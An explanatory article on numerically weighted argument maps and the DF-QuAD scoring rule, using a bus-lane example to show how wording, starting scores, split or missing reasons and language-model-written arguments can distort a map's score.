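# How numerically weighted argument maps fail in AI-assisted deliberation

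## What a weighted argument map is and what its score claims to mean

A weighted argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a claim, in which each reason carries a number and a formula combines the numbers into a score for the claim. Groups draw these maps to work through contested questions, often on websites where participants can add arguments and rate them. More recently, researchers have had large language models write the arguments and assign the numbers, and the formula then computes the verdict. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability, and some software displays it as a percentage of "confidence". But most of the formulas come from work on design decisions and formal logic, where they were meant to rank options or arguments sensibly, not to forecast anything.

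### The bus-lane map

Suppose a city wants to know whether a planned bus lane will speed up travel. The claim at the top of its map, the root claim, is "the new bus lane will shorten average journeys in its first year". It starts with a base score of 0.5. A base score is the number an argument or claim has before anyone takes the other arguments into account. Three arguments bear on the root, with invented scores:

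- Pro A: the city's pilot found shorter journeys (0.6).
- Pro B: planners expect fewer cars (0.3).
- Con C: a neighbouring town's lane changed nothing (0.6).

A and B support the root and C attacks it. Some maps also give each link a number for how strongly the argument, if sound, bears on the claim. This map has no link weights, so the 0.6 on the pilot has to cover both whether the pilot found shorter journeys and how much a pilot's results bear on the permanent lane.

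To get from these numbers to a score for the root takes a combination rule. The one most common in work with language models is DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced. It works like this:

1. For each attacker, take 1 minus its score, and multiply the results together. There is only C, so this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.40.
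2. Do the same for the supporters: (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
3. Subtract the second product from the first: 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12.
4. If the difference is positive, move the root that fraction of the way from its base score towards 1. If it is negative, move the root that fraction of the way towards 0. Here the root goes 12% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.56.

A side with no arguments has a product of 1. For a base score *b* and difference *d*, the final score is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *d* when *d* is positive and *b* × (1 + *d*) when it is negative. Papers often present the same rule using the complements of the two products, as a supporting force of 0.72 against an attacking force of 0.60. Rago, Čyras and Toni note in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that the formula simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5 × *d* when the base score is 0.5.

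Because the rule multiplies, a second argument on the same side adds less than it would alone. Pro B has a score of 0.3 but raises the supporting force only from 0.60 to 0.72. If a supporter has a score of 1, the product is zero and adding more supporters changes nothing. The root's final score also depends on its starting score. If the root had started at 0.8, the same three arguments would have left it at 0.824.

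Most maps have more layers, and their scores are calculated from the bottom up. The extended abstract of the 2016 DF-QuAD paper gives an example about who should control a building's ventilation. One option, central control by a building management system, has two supporting arguments, that it saves energy and that elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the second: user controls are fairly simple anyway, occupants who struggle probably have carers, and the building is aimed at young professionals. With every base score at 0.5, these attackers reduce the elderly-occupants argument to 0.0625, and central control scores about 0.77. The rival option, control by the user, has one supporter and one attacker and stays at 0.5. The paper calculates these scores with an older rule, QuAD, but DF-QuAD gives the same results here. Under QuAD, an opinion with very strong attackers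 could score 0 and then jump when someone added one weak supporter, which DF-QuAD prevents.

The technical name for a weighted argument map is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score. "Bipolar" means that it has supports as well as attacks. A combination rule is called a "gradual semantics", which is a function that assigns each argument a final strength. DF-QuAD is one of several such rules.

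### From Franklin's two columns to language models

Weighing reasons on paper is an old idea. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to Joseph Priestley, who had a hard decision to make, and told him to divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and fill them in over three or four days. Franklin would then estimate the weight of each reason and strike out those that balanced, such as a pro and a con of equal weight, or one pro and two cons that together matched it. The remaining reasons showed which side was stronger. Franklin called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra" and admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebraic quantities. Applied to the bus lane, the method cancels the pilot against the neighbouring town, since each has a weight of 0.6, and leaves the expected fall in traffic, so the answer is "probably yes" without a numerical score.

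The link structure came later, in 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described the Issue Based Information System (IBIS), a way to chart a question, its possible answers and the arguments for and against each. It suited what planners call wicked problems, where knowledge is incomplete, stakeholders disagree, and each decision is connected to others. People used IBIS charts to record the reasoning and did the judging themselves. In 2015, QuAD added base scores and an algorithm to charts of this kind, and engineers used it inside a design tool.

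Online debate sites get their numbers from votes instead. On Kialo, one of the best known, users build a tree of claims under a thesis and rate each claim's "impact" from 0 to 4. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) collected 47,219 Kialo claims on 741 controversial topics, with about 242,000 votes. According to Kialo's help page, *About Voting*, voters should base this single rating on both how true or persuasive a claim is and how relevant it is to the claim above it. Users vote separately and directly on whether the thesis is true.

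Eğilmez, Martins and Leite complained that debate sites collected votes and opinions without reasoning from them, which left the outcomes simplistic. *Social Abstract Argumentation* (Leite and Martins, 2011) offered a remedy. It attached positive and negative votes to a formal graph of arguments and computed each argument's standing from the votes and the graph.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) proposed using language models to build weighted argument maps, in a method called ArgLLMs. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, and arguments about those arguments if the user wants more depth. The model then gives each argument a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the final scores from these. The method is attractive because the verdict follows from the displayed arguments, which can't be assumed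 of a model's free-form explanation, and because a person who disputes an argument can change it and see how the score changes. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the method into a public web tool.

In *MArgE*, a later variant by Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), three models write the arguments and a fourth rates them. It chooses from seven labels, ranging from "certain" to "uncertain", which a fixed table converts into numbers. Another variant, *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), extracts arguments from the transcript of a debate and sets their starting scores partly from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) still uses DF-QuAD for its main experiments.

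### Three readings of 0.56

A city councillor looking at the bus-lane map sees a score of 0.56. The number could be the probability that the claim is true, a degree of acceptability (how well the claim stands up given the arguments on the list), or a summary of what the participants think. The arithmetic is identical in each case, so the councillor can't tell from the number alone which one applies.

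If the score is a probability, 0.56 is a forecast, and the method that produced it can be tested for calibration. A method is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80 of every 100 claims scored 0.8 turn out to be true. One map about a bus lane can't show this. The test needs many maps, on claims that are precise enough to check and whose truth somebody later establishes. A claim about "average journeys" would have to specify whether it covers bus passengers or everyone on the road. It would also have to define the comparison, since traffic might have changed without the lane.

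Nothing in DF-QuAD makes its output a probability in this sense. It guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but so do rival rules, which can give different numbers for the same map. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) shows that, for one class of combination rules, an argument's score can be interpreted as a conditional probability. But that probability is conditional on the scoring of the map itself, so a score can satisfy the laws of probability and still be badly wrong about bus lanes.

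The technical papers mostly describe their scores as measures of acceptability. Alfano and colleagues define 0 as total rejection of an argument, 1 as total acceptance, and the values between as degrees of acceptance. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), which looks for possible agreements between people in conflict, also defines strength as acceptability. On this reading, 0.56 means that the listed reasons, at the listed weights, raise the claim's acceptability slightly above its starting value. If someone adds a fourth argument, the score will change, but that does not mean the old score was wrong.

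Acceptability can also mean several things. Prakken's *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* separates logical strength (how well the premises and the other relevant arguments support a conclusion), dialectical strength (how well an argument holds up in a critical discussion) and rhetorical strength (how well it persuades an audience). Prakken argues that anyone proposing a scoring rule should say which kind of strength it models, because a rule that suits one can fail for another. For example, a standard way to persuade is to raise an objection to your own case and answer it. Suppose the person who wrote pro A adds the objection that the pilot ran in the school holidays (0.5) and the reply that the city corrected for that (0.8). Under DF-QuAD the reply cuts the objection to 0.1, but the weakened objection still lowers pro A from 0.6 to 0.54 and the root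 from 0.56 to about 0.54, even though the case may have become more persuasive.

Prakken also asks whether a box in a map holds a statement, such as "planners expect fewer cars", or a whole inference from premises to a conclusion. If it holds a statement, supports and attacks are reasons for or against believing it, and it makes sense to weigh them against each other. If it holds an inference, an extra supporter may back up only one of several premises, so it is much less clear that the score should rise. Every box in the bus-lane map holds a statement.

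The last reading fits the voting sites. If the base scores are averages of residents' ratings, 0.56 reflects the residents' opinions. *Capturing Bottom-Up Argumentation* quotes Leite and Martins as wanting to give online debates "formal, justifiable and yet subjective outcomes", which describes these sites fairly. In *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning*, Ganzer, Criado and colleagues (2023) have participants rate how desirable each statement is, from −1 to 1, and separately how far they accept each link, from 0 to 1. In their example, three residents rate a proposed sports centre at 0.9, −0.5 and −0.5. The plain average is about −0.03, and no later event could prove that figure true or false. One can still test how well it represents the participants, for example by polling them again or by looking at how much disagreement the average hides, but a score could pass that test even if all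 the participants were wrong about journey times.

In practice people switch between the readings. Freedman and colleagues call the output of an ArgLLM a "degree of acceptability", but their opening illustration labels it "75% confidence". The illustration scores the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, with one supporting argument at 0.85 and one attacking argument at 0.70. If the claim had started at 0.5, DF-QuAD would have returned 0.575. To end at 0.75 under that rule, it must have started at about 0.71, so most of the displayed confidence was there before either argument was counted. Their system labels a claim true when its score is above 0.5, a cut-off they chose for convenience and did not tune. Scores of 0.56 and 0.95 therefore get the same label, and counting correct labels can't show whether 0.56 was the right number.

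### Questions of value

Only the first reading can be calibrated, and only when someone can check the answer to the question. No later measurement will settle whether the city should build the bus lane, so there is no outcome to calibrate the scores against and no way to correct them if they run too high.

The factual claims under the root (journey times, cost, collisions) can each have a probability, and people can check those. The root can have an acceptability score or a summary of opinion, as long as it is labelled as such. Two residents may agree on every probability in the map and still disagree about the root because one cares more about parking. Neither has made a mistake that better calibration would fix. The council could also replace the root with a question that does have an answer, such as whether most residents will back the lane in next year's survey, but that is a forecast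 of opinion and leaves open whether the lane is a good idea.

A single map can easily mix the two kinds of question. In a worked example from Alfano and colleagues, the claim "Introducing a carbon tax reduces CO₂ emissions" starts at 0.7. The supporting argument is that the revenue can go into renewable energy (0.8), and the attacking argument is that the tax raises costs for households and firms (0.6). Their combination rule, which is not DF-QuAD, gives 0.712, but would give about 0.82 without the attack. Higher household costs are a reason to dislike the tax, but hardly evidence that emissions won't fall. The 0.712 may be fine as a record of how the debate went, but it isn't purely an estimate of the probability that the tax reduces emissions, because a political objection lowered it.

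### Terms for checking and combining probabilities

The Brier score is one of two standard measures for checking a score that is supposed to be a probability. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.56 that the lane will shorten journeys scores (1 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.19 if it does and 0.56² ≈ 0.31 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

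Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts by similar confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by group size. Say a method scores 60 claims at 0.9, of which 45 (75%) are true, and 40 claims at 0.6, of which 24 (60%) are true. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low ECE isn't enough to make a method useful. If half the claims in a set are true, a method that scores every claim at 0.5 has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

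A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If pilots show shorter journeys 90% of the time where the permanent lane would work, and 30% of the time where it wouldn't, a pilot that shows shorter journeys has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, we update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, so this pilot result would turn even odds into 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

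Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, the pilot adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the total of 1.10 converts back to a probability of 0.75 again. The bus-lane map's 0.56 corresponds to log-odds of about 0.24, or a likelihood ratio of 1.27. So anyone who takes both the starting 0.5 and the final 0.56 as probabilities is committed to the view that the three arguments together are 1.27 times more probable if the lane will work than if it won't.

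Multiplying the separate ratios of several pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true or false, learning some of them doesn't change the probability of the rest. Suppose a pilot succeeds 90% of the time for lanes that work and 30% of the time for lanes that fail. Two independent pilots should then both succeed 81% of the time for lanes that work and 9% of the time for lanes that fail. If the second "pilot" is a newspaper report of the first, both will look good 90% and 30% of the time.

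## Choosing, wording and dividing the arguments

The bus-lane map's score of 0.56 comes from three arguments and a starting score. Before anyone could rate those arguments, somebody had to word the root claim, set its starting score, choose which reasons to list and decide how many boxes to give each reason. These choices can change the final score as much as a serious disagreement about the ratings would, but the finished diagram shows little sign of them.

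### Wording the claim

The root claim is that the lane "will shorten average journeys in its first year". Suppose the council rewrites it as "the lane won't make average journeys longer". The evidence from the neighbouring town, where a lane changed nothing, then switches from attacking the claim to supporting it. The claim now has three supporters and no attackers, so DF-QuAD gives it 0.944. A weaker claim should score higher, but a summary that reports "94%" for the bus lane could mislead residents into thinking that the lane will probably help.

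People can also give different numbers to two descriptions of the same event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built an account of probability judgment around this. In their experiments, people judged an event more probable when its general description was "unpacked" into a list of the ways it could happen, and less probable when the alternative was unpacked. Rottenstreich and Tversky later gave people a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. These are the same outcomes, but the second group's median was higher. On this evidence, a council that asks whether journeys will get shorter "rather than stay the same or get longer" should expect somewhat lower ratings than one that asks only whether they will get shorter.

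Listing specific cases can also lower the judged probability. Wisniewski and co-workers found that people judged a description less probable when it listed unrepresentative cases than when it was general. So a campaigner who adds far-fetched ways the lane might help could make the claim seem less likely.

Wording also affects the probability people start from before they think about the evidence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested two wordings of a question about the weather. University of Chicago undergraduates who judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week gave a median of 0.30. When the question was whether the week's highest temperature would fall on a Sunday, the median was 0.15, according to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*. The first wording suggests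 two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and a starting point of 1/2, while the second suggests seven days and a starting point of 1/7.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment under Uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect again in most of the scenarios, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one of the judgment questions, or in a study where people chose between two options and some received a real reward. The bias seems to be real but smaller and less consistent than the weather question suggests.

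The root of a weighted map is nearly always a yes-or-no claim, so an unsure person will tend to start near 0.5. If the same person is asked whether journeys will shorten, stay the same or lengthen, the natural starting point is a third for each.

### Who has to prove the case

The root's base score also determines which side bears the burden of proof. With the same three arguments, the root ends at about 0.82 if it starts at 0.8, but at only about 0.30 if it starts at 0.2. A council that expects supporters of a new scheme to prove its worth would start low, and one that expects objectors to prove their case would start high.

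If the score is meant as a probability, neither attitude should affect it. The starting score should be something like the share of comparable bus lanes that have shortened journeys. A council that wants strong proof before it spends money can refuse to act on any score below 0.8, but it shouldn't also lower the starting score, because that would count its caution twice.

Participants can also enter the burden of proof as an argument. If somebody adds the con "nobody has studied this road" and participants rate it 0.5, the root falls from 0.56 to 0.46. But a lack of studies is not evidence that the lane will fail, and it is an equally good reason to doubt a claim that the lane will fail. If the objection belongs anywhere, it should be an attack on pro A, on the ground that the pilot took place on a different road.

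### Reasons that never reach the map

Without con C, the bus-lane map scores 0.86. Without pro B, rated only 0.3, it scores exactly 0.5. DF-QuAD makes no allowance for reasons that nobody entered. An empty side has the same effect on the score whether people searched for a month and found nothing or never looked.

Readers don't seem to allow for this enough when a map is thin. The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 experiment on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), used a tree of reasons why a car won't start. It had seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with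 three main branches missing.

The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only some of them there and spread the rest over the remaining branches. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb note that both novices and experts did this. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three possible causes: people can't call the missing faults to mind, they are unsure what "all other" covers, or they find the tree credible as it stands. The cause matters for argument maps because a prompt to think harder would help with the first but probably not with the last.

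A fault tree at least has a branch for causes not listed elsewhere, and its numbers must add up to 100. A typical argument map has neither feature, so nothing in the map shows when a con is missing, and adding one doesn't require changing any other number.

### Dividing a reason into parts

Pro A is the argument from the city's pilot. Suppose the person drawing the map enters it as two arguments, "journeys were shorter in the morning peak" and "journeys were shorter in the evening peak", and participants rate each one 0.5. Both ratings are lower than the original 0.6, so nobody seems to be exaggerating. The supporters' product is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175, the difference is 0.40 − 0.175 = 0.225, and the root rises from 0.56 to 0.6125, even though the city has no more information than before.

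Splitting only con C in the same way gives 0.485, which would turn the verdict from true to false under the ArgLLM cut-off of 0.5. Splitting both A and C gives 0.5375, which is closer to the original but still different.

For the split to make no difference, each half of the pilot would need a rating of about 0.37, because (1 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.40. With three parts, each would need about 0.26. A participant would have to mark down a solid evening-peak result heavily because the morning result is in a separate box.

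A worse case arises when the parts are premises that must all hold. The pilot supports the claim only if the city measured journeys correctly and the pilot road resembles the permanent one. If each premise has a probability of about 0.775 and they are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.6, the original rating. If the map lists them as two separate supporters, each at 0.775, DF-QuAD returns about 0.68. It treats each premise as a reason that can stand on its own, but neither supports the claim without the other. The answer to Prakken's question of whether a box holds a statement or a whole inference therefore affects the result.

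Decision analysts encountered the problem decades ago in value trees, which break down a choice such as buying a car into attributes and give each attribute a weight. In a 1983 study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, one group weighted four attributes of a car. Another group weighted five, because the researcher had split cost per mile into depreciation and operating costs. The second group gave the two cost items more weight in total than the first group gave cost per mile, and both groups gave the other attributes the same weights.

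Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this more thoroughly. Eight groups of business students evaluated hypothetical jobs on security, income and career opportunities, presented in different combinations of general and detailed attributes. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group, who saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", gave the parts 0.20 and 0.24, each less than 0.30 but 0.44 in total. The bias appeared under several weighting techniques, though somewhat smaller under those that derived the weights from judgments of whole jobs.

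DF-QuAD would reduce this excess, because it multiplies instead of adding. Two supporters at 0.20 and 0.24 have a combined force of 1 − 0.80 × 0.76 ≈ 0.39, which is less than their sum of 0.44 but still well above the 0.30 for the undivided reason.

Researchers disagree about how well the splitting bias describes individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that averages over large groups don't describe anyone's behaviour, and that averaged weights drift towards equality anyway. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that dividing an attribute could lower or raise its weight, and could change which attribute ranked highest. The group effect is what matters for a map that averages many residents' ratings, but the direction of the error is harder to predict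 when one analyst scores the map alone.

### Why more boxes mean more weight

A related bias affects probabilities directly. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by spreading probability evenly over the listed options and then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how someone has divided the possibilities, an effect called "partition dependence".

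In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgment professionally, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw five ranges, with a single range for "more than 1,000", and the other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

Knowing about a subject reduces the effect of how it is divided, but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen also asked MBA students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which the students knew nothing about, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when this was one branch of four and 75% when it was three of the four, which is what spreading the probability evenly over the branches would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were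 25% and 50%.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a mixture of the person's support for the event and a prior belief in equal shares. In its simplest form:

stated probability = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × underlying belief

Here *w* is how strongly the even spread pulls on the answer. For the society's membership, the equal shares are 20% and 80%, and both medians fit a *w* of 0.25 and an underlying belief of about 9%. The same calculation gives a *w* of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for the Jakarta index. These figures are rough, because the calculation treats medians from different groups as one person's answers, but they show how much of an answer can come from the layout when people know little.

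Dividing a possibility into separately rated boxes seems to affect judgments more than describing it at greater length. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples did not raise the probability people gave to "a school other than Wharton" topping a business-school ranking. The total rose significantly when each school had its own branch and people estimated each one separately. An argument map also rates each argument in a separate box, so it resembles the version in which the bias appeared.

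None of these experiments used argument maps, which are probably more vulnerable because their base scores have no fixed total. In a value tree or a set of exclusive outcomes, weight given to one item has to come from another. In an argument map, a participant can give 0.5 to every fragment of the pilot argument without lowering the score of the argument about the neighbouring town.

### When a language model writes the list

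A model can fill both sides of a map in seconds, which helps reduce omissions. But if a method requests a pro and a con for every statement, the model will usually supply both, even when no serious con exists. Suppose the root claim is "the bus lane will need road markings", with a starting score of 0.5 and a pro rated 0.9. The pro alone raises the root claim's score to 0.95. If the model then writes a con only because the prompt required one, and the con is rated 0.4, the score falls to 0.75. With a rating of 0.05, the score would have fallen only to 0.925, so the damage depends on whether the model gives its own weak objection a low rating.

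Adding filler to both sides also changes the root's score. If the bus-lane map gains one extra pro and one extra con, each rated 0.5, both products halve. The difference between them falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and the root drops from 0.56 to 0.53. Three such pairs bring it below 0.51. In general, a matched pair with rating *s* multiplies the difference by 1 − *s*, which pulls the root towards its starting score. If a method adds pairs like this to every map, claims with overwhelming evidence will look undecided.

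The opposite instruction, to leave out arguments that do not exist, can also produce a poor map. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, gave models this instruction and asked them to timestamp every item. The models mapped a European Parliament session with Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced produced noticeably different maps, and Gemini's included no cons. The recording consisted of opening remarks by the committee's chair and by Lagarde, so there may have been few objections to find. If so, a map with no cons could represent the speeches accurately but still be a poor basis for judging the ECB.

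GPT-3.5's map also had a root that wasn't a claim. Its first position was "Concern about inflation levels", and the supporting arguments included the fact that inflation had fallen to its lowest level since July 2021, which is a reason to be less concerned. The position can't be true or false, so we can't tell which side the fact belongs on, and any score for it would be meaningless.

Anastasiou and De Liddo work on BCause, a discussion platform that uses the IBIS layout of issues, positions and arguments. When a moderator uploads a transcript, the software extracts a draft map, which moderators then review and correct. The paper *BCause* lists the extraction settings as three to ten positions per issue, one to four arguments per position, and an adjustable balance that favours supporting or opposing arguments.

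BCause draws maps without computing a root score, so these settings can't distort one there. They would if someone ran DF-QuAD on such a map. For a position with a starting score of 0.5 and four arguments all rated 0.5, three pros and one con give about 0.69, two of each give 0.5, and one pro and three cons give about 0.31. The operator would have chosen the verdict through the balance setting before anyone rated an argument. Moderators can catch an argument in the draft that isn't in the transcript, but if the extraction stops at four, the fifth never appears in the draft for them to judge.

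Software can also put an argument on the wrong side. Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025), in *AM4DSP*, trained models to sort BCause statements into supports and attacks. On a test set of 500 new statements, their best model had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.90. Another model trained on the same data scored 0.34. If software files the pilot as an attack, that one wrong label lowers the bus-lane root from 0.56 to 0.23.

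The form of the request also affects a model's numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for several estimates of a probability with asking for several estimates and a weight for each. Asking for weights widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same problem by 3.88 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the gap by less than 0.07 points, so almost all of the effect came from asking for them. The weights apply to rival estimates, not to arguments, and Jhang did not test negated claims. Still, the result is a reason to check a model's scores under more than one wording and output format.

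### Checking the list of arguments

One check is to map the negated claim as well. People or a model have to build this second map from scratch, without seeing the first, because a flipped copy of the first map tests nothing. If the same arguments swap sides and keep their ratings, and the root starts at 1 minus its old starting score, DF-QuAD always gives 1 minus the old result, which is 0.44 for the bus lane.

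A gap between the two maps then points to the wording or the choice of arguments. Suppose both groups list "nobody has studied this road" as a con with a rating of 0.5. The claim scores 0.46 and its negation 0.37. These add up to 0.83, which is 0.17 short of 1, because both groups have counted a lack of evidence as evidence against the statement they were assessing. But the check cannot detect a fault that both maps share. If both groups split the pilot into two arguments, the scores are 0.6125 and 0.3875, which add up to 1. The scores also add up to 1 if neither group has heard of an important study.

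Splitting and merging the reasons reveals the first of those faults. The mapmaker divides each main reason, asks for fresh ratings, then merges the parts and asks again, preferably with different raters so that nobody copies the earlier numbers. With the ratings used above, the bus-lane map's result ranges from 0.485 to 0.6125 depending on which side gets the extra box. A council that sees this range should not read much into 0.56. If the pilot's two halves score more together than the pilot does as a whole, raters can compare both versions and agree on a single rating for the two halves together.

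The range doesn't show which division is right. Sometimes a split reveals real information, for example when the evening result comes from a separate measurement that people had overlooked, and then the score should rise. This check also can't find a reason that is missing from every version. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a statistical correction, which estimates how strongly a person's weights are biased towards an even spread and then removes that bias. The correction assumes that people start from an even spread. It was also designed for value trees, so its estimates would not carry over to base scores without new tests.

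The obvious way to find missing reasons is to ask both opponents and supporters of the claim to add what the map lacks, since each side knows objections that the other has no motive to look for. This works better than a box for "all other reasons", which people would probably underrate, as the mechanics did. It still misses reasons that no participant knows and reasons that embarrass both sides. Opponents may also add several versions of one objection, by accident or on purpose, so the merging check has to come after this step.

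Invented arguments need a different check, because opponents have little reason to remove a weak con from their own side. For a map of a real debate, a curator can use a timestamp to confirm that somebody made each argument. For a map that a model writes without a source debate, the nearest equivalent is to ask who holds the view or what evidence supports it, and to accept that one side may have no serious argument. Timestamps don't show whether an argument is good or what the software left out of the map.

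## Setting the weights

Once a map has its arguments, each of them needs a number. If a resident rates pro A, the bus-lane pilot, at 0.6, that could be an answer to any of these questions:

- How likely is it that the city really measured shorter journeys?
- If it did, how much does that tell us about the permanent lane?
- How persuasive do people find the argument?
- How many people endorse it?

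DF-QuAD takes only one number per argument, but a resident could sensibly answer 0.95 to the question about the measurements and 0.5 to the one about the permanent lane, and not know how many neighbours endorse the argument.

### Truth and relevance in a single rating

Suppose someone adds the con "the lane won't operate on Sundays". This is certainly true, but it hardly matters because few people travel on Sundays. Someone else adds "the water company will dig up the road for most of the year". There is only a 10% chance of that, but it would ruin the lane's first year. A careful rater who multiplies truth by relevance could give each con 0.1, and either one alone would lower the root from 0.56 to 0.54.

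The council should treat the two very differently. A phone call to the water company could settle the roadworks question. If the company confirms the roadworks, the con's rating rises to 1 and the root falls to 0.36, which is still too high, because DF-QuAD lets the pros offset even a decisive con. If the company has no such plans, the root goes back to 0.56. The point about Sundays needs no phone call, but a map with one number per argument doesn't show which 0.1 is worth checking.

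Some formal work weights truth and relevance separately. Spaans (2021), in *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation*, gives one weight to an argument's premises and another to the inference from them to the conclusion. The inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly" has a weight of 0.95, because most birds fly. The inference from the same premise to "Tweety is yellow" has a weight of 0.05, although the premise is just as certain. Spaans noted that researchers had no standard way to combine such weights into one strength for the whole argument, and proposed 13 principles for judging possible methods. One is that an argument should have a strength of 1 if its premises and inference are both certain.

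ArgLLMs combine an argument's truth and relevance in one score. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) reprints the prompt that Freedman's team wrote for rating arguments. The model has to judge how "compelling" a case the argument makes, how well it supports or refutes the statement above it, and how accurate and truthful it is. It then combines these judgments of persuasiveness, relevance and truth into one percentage, the likelihood that the argument is "valid". Kialo's impact votes also combine truth and relevance. The obvious fix is to ask for two numbers, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses a version of DF-QuAD that puts separate weights on the links.

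### Why a strength is not a probability

Even a rating with one clear meaning may not be a probability that the claim is true. Pro B, that planners expect fewer cars, has a strength of 0.3. If it were the only argument, it would raise the root from 0.5 to 0.65. But if the resident who wrote 0.3 meant that the lane has a 0.3 probability of shortening journeys, given what the planners expect, the root should fall. With a prior of 0.5, the planners' view would then be evidence that the lane won't shorten journeys, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and the root should be 0.3.

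The two scales have different neutral points. An irrelevant supporter has a strength of 0, and a supporter cannot count against the claim at any strength. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves an even prior at 0.5.

For a single supporter of strength *s* and a root that starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD agrees with Bayes' rule if the likelihood ratio is (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*). A strength of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9, 0.6 to a ratio of 4, and 0.9 to a ratio of 19. A pilot with a ratio of 3 should therefore get a strength of 0.5. This conversion fails if the map has a second argument or the root starts at a value other than 0.5. For example, two independent pilots with a ratio of 3 each should multiply the odds by 9, but two supporters at 0.5 multiply them by only 7.

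A rating that measures the truth of the premise causes a similar problem. Suppose the lane has a 60% chance of working if the planners expect fewer cars and a 40% chance if they don't. A council that has no idea what the planners expect should start at 50%. If it then learns that there is only a 30% chance they expect fewer cars, its estimate should drop to 46%. DF-QuAD would count the 30% as support and raise the estimate to 65%.

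### Ratings and votes from people

The simplest way to get a weight is to ask someone for it. Oren and Yun (2025) argue in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* that people struggle to give an exact value and confuse an argument's initial weight with how acceptable it seems once they have considered the other arguments.

The confusion can make a map discount an argument twice. Suppose con C, about the neighbouring town, deserves a weight of 0.6 by itself, and someone attacks it with "that town never enforced its lane" (weight 0.5). DF-QuAD cuts con C to 0.3, and the root rises to 0.71. But a rater who knew about the enforcement problem might have given con C 0.3 from the start. The attack then cuts it to 0.15, and the root ends at about 0.79.

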